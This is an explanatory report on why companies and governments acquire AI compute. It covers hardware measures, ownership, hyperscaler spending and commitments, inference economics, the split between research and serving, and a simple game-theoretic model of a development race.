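# Why states and investors acquire AI compute: strategic, financial and operational motives

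## What AI compute is and who buys it

AI compute is the specialised hardware used to train and run artificial intelligence models, and the processing capacity it provides. AI chips do the processing, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The most common AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and its competitors first sold for video games. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are alternatives to the GPU.

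Cloud companies, AI developers, governments and investment funds buy AI compute for different reasons. A company with a popular chatbot needs machines to answer its users. A government may want machines inside its borders in case foreign suppliers cut it off. The buyer's reason determines what would make the purchase a success and what the buyer is likely to do if demand falls.

### What the money buys

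An AI chip needs other equipment to work. Manufacturers mount several chips in a server, along with memory and ordinary processors, and operators wire thousands of servers together so that they can work on a single job. The servers need a building, a cooling system and enough electricity to run them all.

Few buyers pay for every layer themselves. OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the developer of Claude) use their large partnership deals to buy reserved GPU capacity, network bandwidth and storage rather than property, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*. Other firms own their chips but rent floor space from a "colocation" provider. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, buys chips directly and owns most of its data centres, though it is leasing more as it expands.

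The chips are used for training, which produces or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model to answer requests. A training run ends after weeks or months, whereas inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Many chips can do either, so an outsider who sees a delivery of GPUs learns little about how the buyer plans to use them.

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents rather than number of chips, because newer chips are much faster than older ones. The H100 is a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip makers' shipments, divides each chip's peak speed at dense 8-bit arithmetic (low-precision calculations that AI models tolerate well) by the H100's. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research group that tracks AI hardware, put shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly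 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents, so each TPU counts as about two and a half H100s.

The unit is convenient but crude. For instance, it ignores memory speed, which matters a lot for inference. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

Data centre builders more often measure compute in gigawatts, the electrical power that a site or a company's whole fleet can draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt varies because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 100,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is around 500,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at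 the first date and nearly 900,000 at the second.

### How much there is, and who owns it

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so only about 16 million were running if the typical lag is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. All these figures are estimates because most chip makers do not publish exact sales, and researchers have to infer them from revenue.

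The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Quarterly sales of new capacity, a separate measure, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023, according to Epoch AI. In the last quarter of 2025, the makers in Voronoi's chart shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, two thirds of them from Nvidia. Extrapolating the 2.5-fold sales growth from there gives a world total somewhere above 30 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026. AI hardware worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

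AI compute is concentrated in a few companies and countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, a 2025 essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the United States' share of AI supercomputing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

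Companies that use AI chips do not always own them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on and rent the rest from cloud companies.

### What the largest buyers are spending

Capital spending is what a company pays for long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. For 2026, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total at $828 billion, not far below the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence. The total includes some spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

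In the third quarter of 2026, the four largest spenders other than SpaceX spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They were heading for $720–740 billion over the full year. Fortune's *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026) puts the same four companies' 2024 spending at just over $200 billion, while Fitzgerald's percentages imply closer to $250 billion. On either figure, annual spending has roughly tripled or more in two years.

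According to Fitzgerald's figures, Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because third parties were late delivering capacity, not because it wanted less compute.

Commitments are contracts for spending that has mostly not happened yet. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion, made up of about $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders, according to a Bloomberg tally reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet had over $1 trillion in commitments, nearly eight times its level a year before, and Meta had over $800 billion.

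This total isn't comparable to one year's capital spending because some of the leases run for 30 years, and adding the two together would count some of the same equipment twice. It also includes money for things other than AI compute, such as Meta's consumer gadgets and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. It leaves out existing leases and debt, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on the same figures. Bloomberg's July total of $2.4 trillion did not include Oracle, so the apparent increase of $600 billion in three months is partly due to adding that company.

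### One set of chips, many payers

Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how many parties can have a stake in the same machines. Nvidia designed the GPUs, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactured them using lithography equipment that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. xAI bought them, opened the site in 2024 and used it to develop its own models. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent the entire facility, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of its larger successor, Colossus 2. Anthropic's customers, in turn, pay for a program that writes code or answers questions, and most of them don't know or care where it runs.

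Many purchases also involve a cloud company and a lender. The cloud company buys or leases the hardware and rents it to developers. It has to pay for the chips long before the rent covers their cost, and even very rich firms can no longer fund the difference from their own earnings. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total (all but Microsoft) spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. So they borrow or get someone else to pay early. IT之家 reported that Oracle, for example, told investors it plans to use financing from its suppliers and prepayments from its customers.

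The roles also overlap. Nvidia has become a major investor in the developers and infrastructure builders that buy its chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure*. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the big cloud companies' order backlog of roughly $2 trillion. Anyone who lends to a cloud company because of those orders therefore depends largely on two AI developers, and may never have dealt with either.

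No single motive explains the purchase of a given set of chips. Nvidia wants the sale, and as an investor it also wants its customers to stay solvent. The lender wants interest and values the chips mainly as collateral. The cloud company wants rent that exceeds its costs, and Anthropic wants computing power. An owner's motive can also change. xAI used Colossus 1 to build models and now rents out the same servers.

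### Chips are a stock, processing is a flow

IAPS compares compute to two earlier strategic resources, oil and steel production capacity. All three are scarce and concentrated, and a state that controls the supply can deny it to others. But in how it is used, compute resembles steel production capacity and not oil.

Unused computing time cannot be stored for later the way oil can. A chip provides 24 chip-hours a day, and any that go unused are lost. If Colossus 1 stood idle for one day, its owner would lose about 7.2 million H100-equivalent hours and could not recover them by running the site harder the next day. A steel mill's capacity is similar, because a mill that closes for a month never makes that month's steel.

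Owners can partly work around this by shifting non-urgent work to quiet hours and by storing what the chips produce, since a trained model keeps indefinitely. They can also stockpile chips, but this stores productive capacity rather than output, and the chips go out of date. According to Epoch AI's figures, AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a chip stored for two years would be much less cost-effective than a new one.

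Growth in the world's stock of AI compute also shrinks the share of any owner who stops buying. An owner who held 3% of the stock at the start of 2025 and bought nothing all year held 1% at the end. A hospital that uses its chips to read scans can ignore this, but a government or laboratory that wants to keep up with a rival has to keep buying to maintain its position.

### What counts as a motive

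In this report, a buyer's motive is whatever would have to change for it not to buy. If a company says it is buying compute to serve its chatbot's users, that is its motive if it would cancel the order on learning that those users were about to leave, but it has some other motive if it would buy anyway.

Public justifications are weaker evidence. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has likened the current spending to the early years of the company's cloud business, when Amazon invested well before demand caught up. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* describes the analogy as a way to reassure investors. Jassy may also believe it, but an executive with nervous shareholders would have good reason to say it either way, so the statement is little evidence of what he believes.

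Side effects of buying compute can also be mistaken for motives. Epoch AI considers the expansion of OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in GPU rental prices in early 2026, which hurt smaller rivals. Hurting them was probably not the motive, since both companies had fast-growing revenue, needed the capacity, and would presumably have bought it even if prices had stayed flat. Meta's plan to rent out some of its compute, mentioned by Morales in *Big Tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, is harder to classify. Rental income was part of Meta's motive only if it would have bought fewer chips with no prospect of tenants.

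That last case shows a weakness in the definition. If a buyer has two reasons and either would be sufficient alone, removing one changes nothing, which would seem to imply that the buyer had no motive. The practical fix is to ask which reason's removal would shrink the order most, and whether removing both would end it. One purchase can then have several motives of different weights, which is probably normal for a company the size of Google.

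The main candidates are these, each with the change that would remove it:

- Running AI services. The customers leave, or the work needs far less compute.
- Training models and doing research. More compute stops producing better models.
- Buying before the need is certain. The buyer becomes confident of getting capacity later, at a tolerable price.
- Government use and national control, including "sovereign AI" projects that governments fund with public money. Foreign capacity becomes as dependable as domestic capacity.
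- Deterrence and bargaining power. Rivals would behave the same whether or not the buyer had the chips.
- Rental income and borrowing against chips. Tenants will not pay enough to cover the cost, or lenders stop accepting the chips as security.
- Holding chips as a store of value. The buyer comes to expect that they will lose value faster than other assets.

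## Running AI services

A company that buys compute to run a service expects to recover the cost of the chips from user fees or advertising. Whether it does depends on how much work a chip does in an hour, what that work sells for and how much of the day the chip is in use.

### How a chip-hour becomes revenue

Language models read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Developers sell tokens by the million to companies that connect their own software to a model. Individuals usually pay a monthly subscription instead.

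A model handles each request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores the intermediate results in memory. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. To produce each token, the chip has to read the stored results and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from memory.

With only one user, the processors spend most of the decoding stage waiting for memory. Operators avoid this by batching, which means reading the weights once and using them to write the next token for hundreds of users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the effect for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. Reading the weights takes just under a millisecond, however many users share the result. The simplest version of the formula, which ignores delays between chips, gives about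 109,000 tokens a second for 100 simultaneous users and about 670,000 for 870. Beyond that point the processors are fully busy, and extra users only make everyone wait longer.

Real racks are slower. After fitting its model to 111 benchmark runs, Epoch AI estimated that the rack produces 400,000 tokens a second, or about 5,600 per chip, with 8,000-token prompts. Longer prompts reduce the output. All the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could together write about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, a length that long coding sessions easily reach.

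Suppose an operator rents a chip for $2.35 an hour, uses it to generate 1,000 tokens a second, and sells them at $1 per million. That is 3.6 million tokens an hour, which sell for $3.60. After rent, the operator keeps $1.25, a gross margin of about 35% (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service).

| Case | Tokens sold per hour | Revenue per hour | Left after rent | Gross margin |
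| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 3.6 million | $3.60 | $1.25 | 35% |
| Speed halves | 1.8 million | $1.80 | −$0.55 | −31% |
| Price halves | 3.6 million | $1.80 | −$0.55 | −31% |
| Utilisation halves | 1.8 million | $1.80 | −$0.55 | −31% |
| Speed doubles and price halves | 7.2 million | $3.60 | $1.25 | 35% |

Utilisation is the share of available chip-hours that the operator uses. Revenue is speed times price times utilisation, so halving any one of them turns the profit into the same loss. The operator breaks even at about 65% utilisation. The last row approximates what happens when better software speeds up everyone's chips and competition forces operators to pass the saving on to customers. The operator then has to sell twice as many tokens to earn as much as before.

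Chips can be busy without earning revenue. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* defines "billable utilization" as the share of serving capacity that goes to paid traffic, which excludes free chatbot use. Subscribers pay the same price however much they use. At the example's break-even cost of 65 cents per million tokens, a $20 monthly subscription covers about 31 million tokens, and the operator loses money on anyone who uses more. This is one reason to cap usage even when there are spare chips.

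Unlike renters, owners pay most of their costs up front. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the up-front cost is spread over five years, operating costs are about a tenth of the total. An owner who loses customers therefore saves little by switching the machines off, and does better to keep selling tokens at almost any price that covers the electricity. A fall in demand would probably lead to price cuts before it left data centres idle.

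### Who uses the world's AI compute

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, so researchers estimate the number from other figures. OpenAI is the easiest case because it has published the power capacity of the data centres it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. It then divides the power capacity by the power needed for each type of chip and its share of the other equipment, which is about 1,450 watts for an H100 and 2,090 watts for a GB200.

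The power-based estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion by the going price of a GPU-hour and got 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 384,000 based on power and 506,000 based on spending.

The evidence on the other developers is weaker. The power figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI estimated how many chips each company had bought and subtracted roughly a quarter to a third for chips not yet running. It then estimated how much of the rest went to each company's AI lab, and it calls its split for Meta "vibe-sy".

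These are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip purchases and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip purchases and a guess at the lab's share |
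| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements about its Colossus sites |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the world's running AI compute if installation takes one quarter and about half if it takes two. A longer delay would also mean Google and Meta had fewer working chips, which would lower the share slightly. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. That seems right, though only narrowly if installation takes two quarters.

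These figures may overstate use, because Epoch AI counts every chip available to a developer, including any that sit idle. They also include research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. That leaves at most about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the running total, for serving the two companies' own customers. Microsoft's servers for OpenAI's models would add at most 0.4 million. Most of the world's AI chips were therefore not running ChatGPT or Claude a year ago.

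### Feeds, advertising and everything else

Much of the remaining compute runs recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements people see. When someone opens Instagram, a model predicts how likely they are to respond to each of many candidates, and the app shows the highest-scoring ones. Meta's recommenders are large transformers, the same type of neural network as language models. Epoch AI reports that Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs and makes trillions of recommendations a day.

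Analysts guessed in mid-2025 that recommendation systems took 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. Meta said early that year that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business, though that includes spending on things other than AI. Epoch AI's median estimate allocates about 0.8 million H100-equivalents to the core business, more than SpaceXAI's entire fleet.

Meta earns money from recommendations through advertising, so its chips pay off if better recommendations keep people scrolling and make them click on more advertisements. Meta sells over $200 billion of advertising a year, and Epoch AI assumes it pays about $1.34 an hour to rent an H100-equivalent. At that price, 0.8 million of them would cost nearly $10 billion a year, which Meta could recover by raising its advertising revenue about 5%. This calculation is crude, because Meta owns most of its chips and some of the extra revenue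 would go on other costs, but it shows why an advertising company might buy AI chips on a large scale even if it sells no tokens.

Like Meta, Google has an advertising business, along with search, maps, translation and self-driving cars. It also gives about half of its AI compute to Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies and provides Gemini models to businesses. It is less clear how compute is used outside Google and Meta. Epoch AI lists smaller language-model developers, companies running models that anyone can download, and groups working on images, biology and robotics as likely users, but doesn't attempt a full breakdown.

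Demand for recommenders has little to do with demand for chatbots. If everyone stopped using chatbots, Meta would have less reason to equip its AI lab but would still want chips for Instagram's recommenders. A large chip order from Meta is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are popular.

### Evidence that users drive purchases

Revenue is the most direct evidence that people want a service. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models on cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. But this difference couldn't account for revenue growing 3.5 times in eight months.

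Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing are better evidence than run rates. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter. In 2025, it reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute and had only $4.5 billion in revenue. Customers now pay enough to cover Anthropic's whole compute bill, including research, which they did not in 2025.

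Anthropic also bought compute on short-term contracts, and says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. It gave this as the main reason for its $567 million operating loss that quarter, though it also booked $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. A buyer that only wanted capacity for a future year would have little reason to pay extra for immediate delivery, so Anthropic evidently needed the chips right away, either for customers or for research.

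Rationing suggests that AI companies acquired compute at least partly to serve customers. Anthropic reduced quotas at peak hours and encouraged people to use its models at quieter times, according to Epoch AI. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that developers see rate limits and blocked third-party tools as signs of a compute shortage. A company turning away paying customers can earn more by adding chips. But it could also serve them by taking chips from its researchers, so rationing partly reflects how the company divides the chips it has.

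The broadest evidence suggests that token use is growing faster than the capacity to serve it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, and an outside estimate puts growth across all providers at about the same rate. If both trends continued, demand would nearly triple relative to supply every year.

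This comparison is rough. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and a token from a small model needs far less compute than one from a large model. Providers also changed their prices during the period. By one measure, the world had spare capacity. The GB200 and GB300 chips alone could have generated 20 billion tokens a second in response to short prompts, while the outside estimate of use is about 5 billion a second, including prompts.

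Capacity looks tight when prompts are long. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each, most of them presumably in prompts. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, these engineers alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, while those chips can generate 500 million with very long prompts. This is potential demand, and a company that gives its staff a generous token budget may later decide that it wasn't worth the money.

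### Flat sales and prices below full cost

The best evidence against ever-rising demand comes from OpenAI. Its revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites insiders who say customers have not increased their spending. OpenAI replied that it is "rapidly growing" and that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter. That quarter ended in September, so the doubling doesn't answer a report about October and November.

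Two flat months at one company do not show that people want less AI. The reports attribute the stall partly to a poorly received model, and Forlini notes that a new Google model was gaining market share at the time. If OpenAI's customers are moving to Google or Anthropic, the world needs about as many chips as before, though OpenAI needs fewer. Run rates are also informal, and OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its own.

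Anthropic's growth has slowed too, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for its coding agent and other products is nearing saturation, though growth of 47% in three months does not look much like it. Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Today's customers cannot justify commitments that large, so Anthropic must be counting on many more customers or on other uses for the chips.

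Investors have also been subsidizing users. In late 2025 Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A full year of revenue at November's rate would only just cover that, before staff and other expenses.

OpenAI may still charge well above the cost of running its models. Epoch AI guesses that it sells access to its GPT models at a gross margin of about 50%. The losses come largely from developing the next model. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* attributes most of the two companies' cash burn, then over $30 billion a year, to training. If prices also had to cover that research, customers would presumably buy fewer tokens, so current usage overstates how much compute users would pay for on their own.

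### Will efficiency remove the need for more chips?

The falling cost of running AI will end the buying of compute, as some people expect, only if use grows more slowly than efficiency. A developer that cuts the compute needed for each answer to a fifth needs fewer chips if people ask for three times as many answers, and more if they ask for ten times as many. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

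The cost of using AI models has fallen. GPT-4o launched at between a quarter and a sixth of the price of GPT-4, an older and weaker model. Estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls range from about tenfold to a thousandfold a year.

But many customers move to the newest models rather than staying at a fixed level of performance. The cost of running the newest models through a given benchmark has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because they are larger and write more reasoning tokens before they answer. A customer who switches to a better model can easily use more compute per question.

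Spending on AI chips has risen even as computing power has become cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. If buyers had bought the same amount of new computing power each year, their spending would have fallen by a third annually. But quarterly sales of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, so spending on chips must have risen by nearly 70% a year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern, with usage growing faster than costs fall. Not all of those chips run services, but there is little sign that efficiency is reducing total spending.

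Anthropic's accounts allow a similar test for a single company. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, yet revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers bought much more. Some of them came for better models rather than lower prices, and the accounts don't show how much of the growth came from each. If models stopped improving while prices kept falling, use might well grow more slowly than efficiency.

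The argument is also stronger for work with a natural limit. People have only so many hours a day to look at Instagram, so once larger recommendation models stop increasing revenue per hour, Meta could run its feeds on fewer chips every year. A chatbot company with flat sales could do the same, but it might not buy fewer chips, because it can move the ones it saves into research, which already takes about half of OpenAI's compute.

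## Training models and doing research

Research compute is all the compute a developer uses to create models, including compute for experiments and for models it never releases. Customers don't pay for it directly. A developer buys it because it expects a better model to bring in more revenue later, or because it fears losing to a rival with a better model.

### Before and after the final training run

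Training a language model begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more likely. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the software reinforces the behavior that led to good results. These two stages make up the final training run of a released model.

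Developers use a lot of compute before the final training run for a new model. They test new designs and mixtures of data on small models, generate synthetic data (text that existing models write for new ones to learn from) and train some models that they never release. After the run, they test the new model's abilities and dangers, and use it to write training data for its successor or for smaller, cheaper models.

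Researchers also run AI agents to write their code. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. Running these agents is inference, but it counts as research compute because its purpose is to develop models.

Using more compute in the final training run improves a model fairly predictably. In early published measurements, a language model's prediction error was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the compute used to train it. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the error by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and reducing it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. A small fall in prediction error can make a model much better at useful tasks, but how much better is hard to forecast.

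Experiments help developers get more from each unit of compute. A training method that gets the same result with half the compute is worth as much as a second cluster of the same size. Developers look for such methods on small models first because testing every idea at full size would be too expensive. Even so, if each test takes 1% as much compute as the final run, testing 400 ideas takes four times as much compute as the final run. With more chips, a developer can test more ideas and test them on larger models, which matters because some methods that improve a small model don't improve a large one.

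### How little goes to final runs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. They compared this with two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, which published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million.

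The accounts give total research compute but not the cost of each run. Denain and Wu therefore estimated the cost for each released model by dividing the number of calculations it needed by the speed of a chip, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. They matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, since developers pay for training some months before a release.

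Suppose a model took 3 × 10^24 calculations to train on Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 calculations a second. If the chips reached a quarter of their peak speed, the run took about 3.4 million chip-hours and cost $6.7 million at $2 an hour. But Denain and Wu allow for 15% to 35% of peak speed in pre-training and $1.50 to $3 an hour, so the same run could have cost between $3.6 million and $17 million. Estimates for reinforcement learning are even less certain, and the article puts its efficiency at 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix.

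MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one product, its Hailuo video generator. Denain and Wu estimate that training one version, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's share may be too high because its total leaves out hardware the company owns.

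These figures are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations. Chips sit idle during experiments while researchers fix bugs or wait for results, whereas developers try to keep them busy during a final run. Even so, final runs would have to cost several times the estimates to make up most of the spending at OpenAI or Z.ai. Three companies are a small sample, and the OpenAI figure is two years old.

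### Research compared with serving customers

Epoch AI also compared what three developers spent on research compute and on inference in 2025:

| Developer | Period in 2025 | Research compute | Inference | Research share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Full year | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

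The Chinese companies' figures come from their listing documents. One conflicts with Denain and Wu's article, which puts MiniMax's research compute spending at $141 million for the same nine months plus the last quarter of 2024, when the company presumably also spent something. If the twelve-month total is too low, the true share for MiniMax's final runs is below 22.6%.

Z.ai's figure was 95% mostly because it had so few customers. It earned $27 million in those six months, about a seventh of what it spent on research compute, so it was clearly not buying most of its compute to run a service.

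The Anthropic figures are less reliable because they come from press reports of the company's "optimistic" projections in December 2025. Epoch AI calculated the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40%. On revenue of $4.5 billion, that margin implies direct service costs of $2.7 billion, which Epoch AI assumed were all for compute.

Anthropic's share offering now makes it possible to check the $6.8 billion total in Epoch AI's breakdown. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that the filing's annual accounts are audited but its 2026 figures are not. Revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, close to the projection. Compute and infrastructure cost $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. In the last quarter, Anthropic earned $0.69 in revenue for every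 dollar it spent on compute, Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Its revenue that quarter was about $2 billion, so it must have spent about $3 billion on compute. This brings the total for the year to roughly $7.3 billion, within a tenth of Epoch AI's figure.

The split between research and inference is harder to confirm. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. These total $12.1 billion, but Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense for the period was $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The research figure probably includes salaries. Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to make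 Anthropic report how many tokens it processes and what each costs, which would help outsiders estimate how much of its compute serves customers.

Epoch AI estimates that the share of OpenAI's compute used for research fell from well over half in 2024 to about half in 2025. Research compute still grew, because OpenAI's total compute more than quadrupled over the same year, but the compute used to serve customers grew faster. Even if OpenAI had used all its compute for research at the end of 2024, half of its compute a year later would have been more than twice as much.

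The even split also leaves out the servers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including the largest plausible figure for those servers would raise inference to about 60% of the total. It is debatable whether they should count, because OpenAI historically received only 20% of the revenue from those customers, and Epoch AI reports that it has received none since the two companies renegotiated their deal in April 2026.

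### A simple model of a race

Developers often say they are in a race, and economists have a standard model of spending in such races, called a Tullock contest. Two developers spend x and y to compete for a prize worth V, which might be the profits from having the best model. Neither gets its money back, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending, so the first developer's chance is x/(x + y).

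The first developer's expected profit is its chance of winning times the prize, minus what it spends:

V · x/(x + y) − x

It should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives:

V · y/(x + y)² = 1

The second developer faces the same problem with x and y swapped, so V · x/(x + y)² = 1. Both equations can hold only if x = y. Substituting x for y gives V · x/(4x²) = 1, so x = V/4.

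Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth $400 billion. Each spends $100 billion and has an even chance of winning, for an expected profit of $100 billion. If one cuts its spending to $50 billion while the other stays at $100 billion, its chance falls to a third and its expected profit to about $83 billion. If it instead raises its spending to $150 billion, its chance rises to 60% but its expected profit falls to $90 billion. So neither wants to change its spending alone. If both cut to $50 billion, each would save $50 billion and still have an even chance, but each would then be tempted to slightly outspend the other.

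With n developers, the same steps give spending of V(n − 1)/n² each, or V(n − 1)/n in total. Five developers competing for $400 billion spend $64 billion each, or $320 billion in total, leaving each with an expected profit of $16 billion. As more developers enter, each spends less, but their total spending approaches the full value of the prize.

In the model, a developer learns nothing from its rivals. But research spills over through publications, rumours and departing staff, and a follower can train its model on a leader's output. Anthropic says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If half of each developer's spending also helps its rival, each developer's equilibrium spending falls from V/4 to V/12, because much of what it pays for no longer gives it an advantage. Copying should also let followers skip experiments and put more of their compute into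 final training runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, so their data don't show how large spillovers are.

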